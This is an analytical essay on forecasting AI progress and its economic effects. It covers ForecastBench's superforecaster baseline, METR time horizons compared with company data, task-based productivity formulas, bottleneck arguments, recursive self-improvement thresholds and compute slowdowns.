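A human baseline can go out of date even when the test keeps changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench regularly tests AI systems on new questions about future events and compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. Some questions come from templates filled with data series, such as share prices or economic statistics. Others come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events.

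The Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in a July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on the questions from prediction platforms. On the data questions, where quick access to statistics helps, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

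The institute based its claim of parity on finding no statistically significant difference. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. However, a noisy comparison can give high p-values even when one side is more accurate.

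The superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, two years earlier. They never saw the questions that the newest AI systems answered, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done. It calls this estimate a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The comparison depends on a conversion that nobody can check directly, as with an old AI model that METR can no longer run.

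Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected three weeks after the announcement. *The copier line*, an independent analysis of the scores on platform questions, reports the company's argument that a continuously improving machine should not be compared with a single snapshot of human performance from July 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its objection is sound if the claim is about people today, because superforecasters in 2026 can use AI, which may make them more accurate than they were in 2024.

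The comparison also puts AI at a disadvantage in one respect. A reader of an earlier post, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, complained that it compares a single model's forecast with the median of a group. Individual errors partly cancel in a median, so the median forecast is usually more accurate than those of most group members. A system could therefore outperform a typical superforecaster and still score below the benchmark's human baseline. This applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

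The projected date of parity depends on which people AI is compared with. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blog post that prompted the institute's announcement, compared AI with professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus. Extending the trend to July 2026 and adding nine months of progress for specialised forecasting software put the best AI at about 31 points and the top professionals at 36. At that rate, AI would catch up about six months later, around the start of 2027. The nine-month estimate was about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it was too small.

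A frozen human score is useful for measuring AI's progress because a moving reference level would make the trend harder to read. It becomes misleading when a forecaster treats the date AI passes that score as the date AI overtakes the best people working at that time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, in which people and AI would again answer the same questions, so that it could compare them directly and measure how far its extrapolation had drifted.

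### Company records of real work

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that METR's benchmark results do not carry over to ordinary work, using figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside the companies. At 80% success, he finds a time horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He estimates that the horizons predicted from tests would be 41 and 33 times as long, which works out to roughly six and nine hours.

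Some mismatch is to be expected from how METR built its tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges. A program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. Real research has more of the conditions that these tasks leave out, which would make work of the same nominal length harder for an AI system. Witkin also objects that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers.

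OpenAI also found a gap, with its models doing worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. People disagree about how to interpret the gap, and defenders of the tests have several answers.

The first concerns whose time is counted. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need, and someone who knows the project might need as little as a tenth of that time, as Naam acknowledges. If company records count the hours of people who know the work, this difference could explain up to a factor of ten. Removing the full factor of ten would leave a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google, or up to two doublings.

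Naam's test-based figures are also partly extrapolations. He calculates them from ECI scores, assuming that the time horizon doubles with every five points. That rule is based on models that METR has measured, and the highest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. A prediction of nine hours is outside that range, so some of the gap may come from error in the conversion.

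The company data also have weaknesses. Employees decide which tasks to give to AI, and they may give it harder ones as it improves, which would hold down the success rate. Some requests are ambiguous or impossible, and sometimes the agent's tools fail. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for these problems, and says the remaining uncertainty does not change his conclusions much. Google has published data for only one period, so its figures can't show a trend.

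OpenAI's own figures also look less discouraging at other success rates. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These four percentages allow a rough calculation with METR's curve if the two groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints). The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 133 in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success on long tasks improved so much that the curve became flatter, which puts the 80% point further below the 50% point.

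The calculation is crude, particularly at 80%, where it extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks, so the close match with Naam's 16 minutes may be luck. But the calculation shows that the slow growth Naam reports at 80% success from June to October is compatible with fairly fast growth at 50%. Naam's numbers are more relevant to unsupervised work, but a researcher who can quickly check the output benefits from an agent that succeeds half the time.

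A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A step with a low success rate can hold up a whole project even when agents do the other steps well.

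If the gap between tests and real work stays at a factor of 33, it delays a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of four months. If the gap widens, as Naam believes, the delay grows too. His evidence for widening covers a few months at one company and one success rate, so it is much weaker than his evidence that a gap exists.

The company data, despite their faults, are the better starting point for a forecast about real research. From a 50% horizon of 133 minutes in October 2026, a month-long task is 6.2 doublings away, which means around May 2029 if the horizon doubles every five months. The projections from METR's suite 1.1 ranged from January 2027 to February 2028.

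## Economic forecasts that hold AI at its present ability

Any forecast of AI's effect on the economy requires an assumption about how capable AI will be. Many economists take their figures from existing experiments and ratings, so a ten-year forecast may describe only the systems of 2023 slowly being adopted in offices. Results also differ widely between forecasters who share a method. Two papers from 2024 used the same formula to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years, and their estimates were less than 1% and nearly 7%.

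### The task-based formula

The formula comes from an economic result called Hulten's theorem. If an activity becomes slightly cheaper, the economy's TFP rises by the percentage saving multiplied by that activity's share of GDP. For example, if bookkeeping accounts for 1% of GDP and its cost falls by 10%, TFP rises by 0.1%.

To get the effect of AI, an economist adds up such savings over every task that AI makes cheaper. Daron Acemoglu of MIT did this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), using four averages in place of thousands of separate tasks:

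TFP gain ≈ E × P × C × L

E is the share of GDP that comes from exposed tasks. P is the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate within the forecast period, and C is the average saving in labour cost when they do. L is labour's share of the value that these tasks produce. The formula includes L because C is a saving on wages, which are only part of a task's cost.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists Acemoglu's values, under which exposed tasks produce $20 of every $100 of output and firms automate 23% of those tasks, worth $4.60. The labour share is 53.5%, so wages make up $2.46 of that, and a 27% saving on those wages is $0.66. TFP therefore rises by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) quotes a ceiling of 0.71% from Acemoglu's 2024 paper, and the same calculation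 gives that figure with a labour share of 57%.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use larger numbers in the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024). With inputs of 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, the gain is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year.

### Splitting the tenfold gap

The amount each input contributes to the gap depends on the order in which the inputs are changed. Tripling E in Acemoglu's calculation adds 1.3 percentage points to the result if E changes first, but 4.6 points if it changes last, because the other inputs are larger by then. Logarithms remove this dependence on order by turning the multiplication into addition. Each input's share of the gap is then the logarithm of its own ratio divided by the logarithm of the overall ratio.

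| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP (E) | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Profitable to automate (P) | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving in labour cost (C) | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour share (L) | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

Four-fifths of the gap comes from E and P, which together determine how much work AI takes on. The saving on each task, which experiments measure most directly, accounts for only a sixth.

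### The age of the inputs

Acemoglu's 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 rated which tasks large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do or speed up. His 23% comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues. Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that this study was about computer vision, software that interprets images. It found that firms would save money by automating only 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision. Acemoglu applied the figure to language models, which may have quite different costs.

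The 27% summarises experiments done before Acemoglu released his paper in April 2024, so they tested AI no newer than that. The labour share of 53.5% describes the economy and is not tied to any generation of AI.

Aghion and Bunel chose their inputs from their own reading of the research available by June 2024. In one result that Cunningham quotes from their paper, employees with an AI assistant were 14% more productive in the first month, and the gain settled at about 25% after three months. An economist could defend either number as the tool's effect.

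The two papers came out two months apart and drew on experiments with the same generation of AI, so the age of their evidence can't explain the tenfold gap between their forecasts. Acemoglu disagreed with Aghion and Bunel about how much work the AI of that time could do and how much of that work firms would hand over to it.

Vintage matters when someone uses either result as a forecast for the 2030s. Better AI would almost certainly raise E, because it could do tasks that earlier systems could not. It would also raise P, since firms automate more when AI is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, but P also depends on regulation, liability and the cost of reorganising a business. The change in C is harder to predict. The saving on a given task should grow, but the average could fall if AI helps less on the newly exposed tasks. Acemoglu argued along similar lines that early experiments cover tasks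 that AI learns easily, and he cut his estimate to less than 0.53% after allowing for harder ones.

L would not rise with better AI. If anything, it would fall as machines took over work that firms now pay people to do.

### Three sets of inputs for 2030

A forecaster can keep the formula and let the inputs improve. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) did this for the United States in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. Their version multiplies the labour share by the fraction of tasks that AI affects, the fraction of instances of those tasks that people or firms do with AI, and the gain on each instance. An instance is one performance of a task, such as reviewing one contract.

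All three scenarios start from the same estimate of how far AI had spread by mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affected 14% of tasks, based on how people used Claude at work in late 2025, and that 10% of the instances of those tasks were done with AI. They chose a figure below the 18% of American firms that used AI in late 2025 because those firms used it for few of their tasks. With the middle scenario's gain per instance, these values imply that AI had raised TFP by only about 0.3% by mid-2026.

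From there, the two fractions rise along S-shaped curves to different values in 2030. The gain per instance stays flat in the modest scenario and grows in the other two.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost per instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
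| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because the economy also builds more capital, such as data centres. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI.

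The modest scenario has inputs close to Acemoglu's and a similar TFP gain of 0.7%. But the gain arrives within six years of 2024, the model's last year before AI, while Acemoglu spreads his over ten. The annual rate is therefore 0.12 percentage points instead of 0.07. The forecast period is another assumption that is easy to miss when comparing annual rates.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. They chose 20%, 30% and 50% as the share of tasks affected to represent the low end, the middle and nearly the high end of Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. So the ratings behind Acemoglu's 20% can also support a number more than twice as large. Korinek and colleagues also took inputs from their August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults, and the median answers led to results near the substantial scenario. But the answers varied widely.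 About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, and 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

### Fixed ability across the published forecasts

Cunningham's collection of 14 forecasts from 2023 to 2025 is the best place to check the claim that many economists in effect assume no further AI progress. The table gives the 12 forecasts whose main assumptions he summarises. The other two, from McKinsey and Tytell, predict gains of 0.1 to 0.9 points a year.

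| Forecast | Date | Added growth, points a year | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | 1.5 | Does tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point difficulty scale |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | 2.8 | Makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | 18 | Automates all tasks within 20 years |
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | 0.07 | Fixed inputs |
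| Bank for International Settlements | May 2024 | 2.5 | Productivity boost taken from the two 2023 forecasts above |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | 0.68–1.3 | Fixed inputs, or a comparison with electricity and computers |
| OECD | December 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | Saves 30% on each task |
| European Central Bank | March 2025 | 0.29 | Acemoglu's method, with tasks rated by GPT-4 |
| Epoch AI | March 2025 | 30 | Automates more tasks as computing power grows |
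| International Monetary Fund | April 2025 | 0.2 | Acemoglu's inputs |
| OECD | June 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | The earlier OECD method, for the G7 countries |
| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | 0.15 | Savings grow from 25% to 40% |

Small differences in the third column mean little, because some forecasters estimate TFP and others labour productivity or GDP. The figures of 18 and 30 also slightly overstate the added growth, because Cunningham summarises them as total growth.

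The broad pattern supports the claim. The two forecasts in which AI automates a growing share of the economy give growth of 18% and 30%, and no other forecast in the collection adds more than 2.8 points. The low forecasters used one value for AI's ability throughout the period. This has much the same effect as assuming that AI will stop improving, though few of them wrote that it would.

The three institutions' low forecasts of 0.07, 0.2 and 0.29 points only partly confirm one another, because much of their agreement comes from one set of inputs. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reused Acemoglu's figures of 23% and 27% with almost the same exposed share, and the European Central Bank used his method. The IMF's economists did, however, shorten the forecast period to five years because the method does not capture long-term transformation.

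The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, relaxed one of the fixed inputs by assuming that savings in labour cost (C) will grow from about 25% to 40% over the coming decades. This makes the eventual gain 1.6 times as large as it would be with constant savings. But the group kept the 23% from the computer-vision study and assumed that firms would adopt AI about as slowly as they had adopted earlier technologies. It expects AI to raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, with the largest annual contribution, 0.2 points, in 2032. Letting only C grow barely changes the forecast for the next decade, as the split of the tenfold gap would suggest.

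AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) sets out Acemoglu's argument for assuming that AI's ability stays low. In his account, easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person, have neither, so an AI system can only imitate what people usually do. As AI takes over the easy tasks, workers move to the hard ones, where it contributes little. Korinek objects that difficulty is continuous, and that AI will keep moving from easier tasks to harder ones, as it has so far.

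METR's November tests give each of them something, since models did worst on tasks that needed judgment but were improving at some of them.

### Earlier limits that did not last

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that forecasters have repeatedly mistaken what AI could do at the time for a lasting limit. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. At the pace they reported, human-level AI was a century or more away. A year later, Frey and Osborne wrote in an influential paper on automation that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. Deep learning, in which a system learns from examples, proved this wrong within a decade.

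Economists then began to describe AI as a "prediction machine". The description suited the systems of 2012 to 2019, which mostly learned to label data, but it did not allow for AI that writes and draws. Erdil's most striking example is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could do. The table omitted programming, mathematics, image generation and reading comprehension, all among AI's best-known abilities by 2025.

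Erdil thinks extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but fails for tasks that AI can't yet do at all, because there is no trend to extend. He expects most of the future economic gains to come from the tasks AI can't yet do. He accepts Acemoglu's estimate as reasonable for a technology that amounts only to better language models.

For the remaining tasks, Erdil reasons from the human brain. AI developers already have enough computing power to match what a brain uses, but they lack a good enough learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take between the computing power people have already used and 10^45 operations, an upper bound based on evolution, with each tenfold step equally likely. If people have already used 10^30 operations, 15 steps remain. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of those steps and gives a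 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, though he thinks the true probability is well above that.

This avoids the problem of old inputs, but the answer depends almost entirely on the assumption that the steps are equally likely, and there is little evidence for that. Erdil's historical examples are more persuasive, even if he picked ones that suit his case. However, they concern ability and do not establish that growth follows once AI gains an ability. AI could program and do mathematics by 2025, yet AI Frontiers found in May 2026 that fewer than 10% of firms in most American industries were using AI, and that it had no clear effect on wages or scientific productivity.

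### The bottleneck argument

A second group of economists accepts that AI will improve very quickly and still expects moderate growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think that an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. They reject the growth forecasts that often accompany this view, such as the 10–15% a year suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely, they argue, and 4–5% is a more reasonable expectation. That would still be a great deal. At 7%, a rate that the investment firm ARK Invest considers plausible, an economy doubles every decade, as Harford (2025) notes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*

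Part of the argument is that most work consists of steps that depend on one another. When one step becomes very cheap, the others, which Charles Jones calls weak links, still limit the result. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Jones thinks AI could well speed up growth eventually, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) emphasises that he reaches this view while accepting continued rapid progress in AI.

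The strength of a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily the economy uses more of a task when that task becomes cheaper relative to others. If σ is 1, the economy uses just enough more of the cheaper task to keep the task's share of spending the same. If σ is below 1, that share shrinks, and further improvements to the task matter less and less. If σ is 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions.

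Korinek and colleagues use a σ of 0.5. A simplified version of their model, in which labour is the only input and workers can move freely between tasks, gives:

output multiple = [(1 − s) + s × c^(1 − σ)]^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending on the tasks that AI improves, and c is their new cost as a fraction of the old one. (When σ is exactly 1, the multiple is c^(−s).) The table applies this to AI that improves 30% of tasks.

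| Productivity on 30% of tasks | Output gain, σ = 1 | Output gain, σ = 0.5 | Output gain, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 23% | 20% | 18% |
| 10 times as high | 100% | 58% | 37% |
| 100 times as high | 298% | 88% | 42% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 104% | 43% |

With σ at 0.5, going from a hundredfold improvement to an unlimited one adds only 16 points. Vast improvements at tasks an AI system already does well could therefore have little effect on the economy.

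*From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026) uses the same reasoning without the algebra. It argues that AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but that output would rise by 20% at most because these sectors make up only about 20% of the American and British economies. The ceiling is low because the article predicts that AI will do little for care, construction or hospitality.

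Jones and Christopher Tonetti have estimated how strongly weak links restrain growth, using a model calibrated on more than 40 years of past automation. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that their model puts output 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

Coey thinks this is a sensible way to measure how much automation contributed to past growth, but finds little in the model that is specific to AI. The model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is slowing them down. It has no separate category for AI that improves AI, or for digital workers whose number can grow much faster than the human population. Coey also doubts that research will produce ideas in the same way once AI does some of it. He admits that proposing such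 additions is far easier than building a model with them.

His objection to the data is the most important one here. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace of automation from data that come almost entirely from before modern AI, although they don't hold AI at its 2023 level. If AI automates tasks at a faster pace, their forecast is too low, for much the same reason that a METR trend is too low when it gives too much weight to GPT-2.

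Moll and Imas also expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags". AI Frontiers gives 40 years for the spread of electricity and 20 for computers, and uses medicine to illustrate why adoption takes time. AI can read some scans more accurately than most radiologists, but hospitals that want to use it must deal with device regulations, malpractice liability and insurers' payment rules. Unlike electricity, AI might shorten some of these delays by helping with the paperwork.

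### How much each explanation accounts for

Acemoglu's forecast is low because he expects AI to take on a small share of work. That share is small partly because of how he judged the AI that already existed, as the comparison with Aghion and Bunel shows, and partly because he applied that judgment to a full ten years. Bottlenecks have almost no effect on his result. A 27% saving makes workers about 1.4 times as productive on the affected tasks, and the table shows that σ matters little even when they are twice as productive.

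Korinek and colleagues' scenarios allow a cleaner comparison because σ is 0.5 in all of them. The simple formula gives a TFP gain 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. On a log scale, the affected tasks account for 31% of that difference, the gain per instance for 33% and adoption for 37%. The first two are assumptions about what AI can do, and together they account for nearly two-thirds of the gap. A forecaster who updated those two but not the adoption rate would get a TFP gain of about 5% instead of 14%.

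The criticism that economists assume AI will stay at its present ability does not apply to Moll, Imas and Jones, who expect rapid progress. Nor does it apply to the economists in a 2026 survey, described in Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, who forecast economic growth of no more than 4% a year even if AI advances rapidly. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in their prior beliefs.

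However, the bottleneck argument also assumes something about AI's ability, because a task is a bottleneck only as long as AI can't do it. In Korinek and Suh's 2024 forecast, tasks also limit one another's contribution to output (σ is below 1), but growth still reaches 18% because AI eventually automates all of them. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in its GATE model may exceed 20% when only 30% of tasks are automated.

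In the simplified formula, the result depends heavily on the share of tasks that AI makes free. If AI made 20% of tasks free and σ were 0.5, output would rise by 56%. Over 15 years, that adds about 3% a year to ordinary growth of 2%, which is at the top of Moll and Imas's range. But cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, make up 62% of American employment in Korinek and colleagues' data. If AI made all their work free, output would be seven times as high with σ at 0.5, or 2.7 times as high with σ at 0, which adds between 7% and 14% a year over 15 years.

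Those figures are far too high as forecasts, since they ignore the cost of chips and electricity and assume that displaced office workers move easily into physical jobs. But they do show that if AI can do most cognitive work, bottlenecks alone are not enough to keep growth as low as 4–5%. Slow adoption has to account for much of the limit on growth. If adoption takes 40 years, as it did for electricity, the same gains add only 2.5% to 5% a year.

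## Developments that trend forecasts leave out

A trend in AI progress combines the effects of many causes, such as bigger budgets, more chips, better training methods and more researchers. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that these causes will keep producing growth at the same rate, and that new causes will appear about as often and matter about as much as before. Forecasters can extend a trend without knowing its causes, which is useful when experts disagree about them. But the calculation doesn't account for a cause that is about to stop.

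The trend alone is weak evidence about its causes. Ho and colleagues estimate that if companies had kept training compute fixed, better algorithms could have supplied about 55% of the yearly rise in capability, with a range of about 18% to 91%. A chip shortage would slow progress sharply at the low end of that range and hardly at all at the high end, but the same trend line fits both.

### The surprises a long trend already contains

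In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) object that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. They also defend the method because it has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields. For example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades (Moore's law), although engineers repeatedly had to replace one manufacturing technique with another.

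The same defence applies to AI. METR's series since 2019 covers the arrival of chatbots, tool-using agents and reasoning models, so its slope already includes their average contribution. A forecaster who extends that slope and then adds extra growth for future breakthroughs counts them twice.

The defence is weaker when the fit window contains few surprises. If large breakthroughs arrive at random and a six-year window contains one, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from less than one a century to almost one a year. The defence fails altogether when a new kind of cause appears that was absent from the window, or when an old cause reaches a limit.

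A forecast that leaves out a development such as reasoning models can be nearly right after one year, but the error grows over time. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the data available at the start of September 2024, a date they chose because it was close to the worst possible. Every model that set a new record after October was a reasoning model, yet their forecast for the following year was only slightly too low. In their data, the speed-up of 2024 added roughly 8 ECI points to the annual rate of progress. A forecast that kept the old slope would therefore be about 24 points too low after three years, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

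### AI that speeds up AI research

When AI does part of the work of improving AI, each advance can make the next one come sooner. Most of the data in a trend that starts in 2019 come from before AI could usefully do this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes work there in 2021–2023 as much like work at any technology company. Staff then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and by 2025–2026 they had agents that could write and edit entire files.

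People call this process recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for anything from slight feedback to full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any increase in human researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

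Their argument follows a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if an improvement that goes all the way round leads to another at least as large:

r × u × k > 1

Here r is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. The term u is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one ECI point higher, and k is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold, which is one unit on a natural-log scale.

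Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the staff and computing power that companies devote to research. They set k at 6.5, based on the relation between models' ECI scores and their training compute. The threshold for u is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach the threshold.

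The estimate of u's actual value comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not establish that AI made engineers faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point (ln 4 / 16), which is below the threshold.

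At 9%, an improvement still has a large effect. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, models gain 4.5 ECI points, research effort rises by 48%, and efficiency eventually becomes 48% higher than it would otherwise have been. The next two rounds add 25% and 13%. The gains keep shrinking, but together they turn the original doubling into an almost fivefold improvement. A forecaster who extends a trend from before the loop existed would therefore predict too little progress, even if the loop never became self-sustaining.

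Two of the inputs are consistent with the recent rise in the ECI. With k at 6.5, a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds 7 ECI points a year, and growth in training compute at its long-run rate of four- to fivefold a year adds about 10. The total of 17 is close to the 16 points a year implied by Ho and colleagues' slope since April 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would lower the threshold to 7% and put the loop above it, but it would also imply that the ECI rises by 25 points a year, much faster than it has.

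The growth of research effort is less certain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows fivefold a year while algorithmic efficiency still triples, r is lower and the threshold rises to about 23%.

The value of u is the weakest part of the calculation. The staff probably overestimated their own gains, and their labour is only one ingredient of research, so 9% may be too high. But 9% is an average over a period that began when AI was of little help, and Cunningham and colleagues think u has been rising. Taken at face value, the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's later staff polls would put u above the threshold if the models had improved by less than seven ECI points in the meantime, but the answers are too informal to be conclusive.

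In a 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose. They don't think the evidence for any bottleneck is overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also begin and then fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, such as in making existing software run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. A shortage of good training data or of computing power for experiments could also limit progress. Experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

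One direct test suggests that AI does little so far to speed up its own development. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 to spend on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest had produced 82 improvements and a 33-fold speed-up, and people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain. AI agents had made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The contest is a single problem that people had already optimised heavily, so agents might do better on newer problems.

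Forecasters who considered the question in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029.

### Models that the public data lack

Public trends date models by their release, but companies have them earlier. OpenAI published a chart showing that its median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from about $150 a day in early July 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that spending rose because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

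A constant delay between internal use and release does not affect the slope of the public trend. If the delay is always two months, the company reaches every milestone internally two months before the public trend shows it. A growing delay lowers the slope. If the delay rises from one month to four over a year, the models released that year represent only nine months of internal progress, and the public trend is 25% too slow. This matters most for forecasts of AI research itself, because the companies use their internal models to do that research.

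### Slower growth in computing power

Other omissions make trend forecasts overestimate the pace of progress. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's total AI computing capacity now grows about 3.3-fold a year. The largest training runs can keep growing faster than total capacity only by using a larger share of it, and they also need electricity and buildings. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

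In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much slower compute growth would delay longer time horizons. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which a company can raise by buying more chips for training or by finding better algorithms.

Better algorithms come from experiments, and in this model the only thing that limits experiments is computing power. Ideas also get harder to find, so the company must keep expanding its experiments to maintain the same rate of improvement. After a while, algorithmic efficiency grows at m times the rate of computing power for experiments, where m is a constant. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, which gives:

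growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + m) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The 1 in the bracket stands for the direct effect of more training compute, and m for its indirect effect through better algorithms. Because time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that γ is constant. If it is, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which then takes twice as long to double.

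The constant γ was checked on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family differ in size but share training methods, so any difference in time horizon should come from compute alone. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. There were some signs that the benefit of more compute levels off at the top of the range.

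One forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, computing power grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then completes month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability on them seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests.

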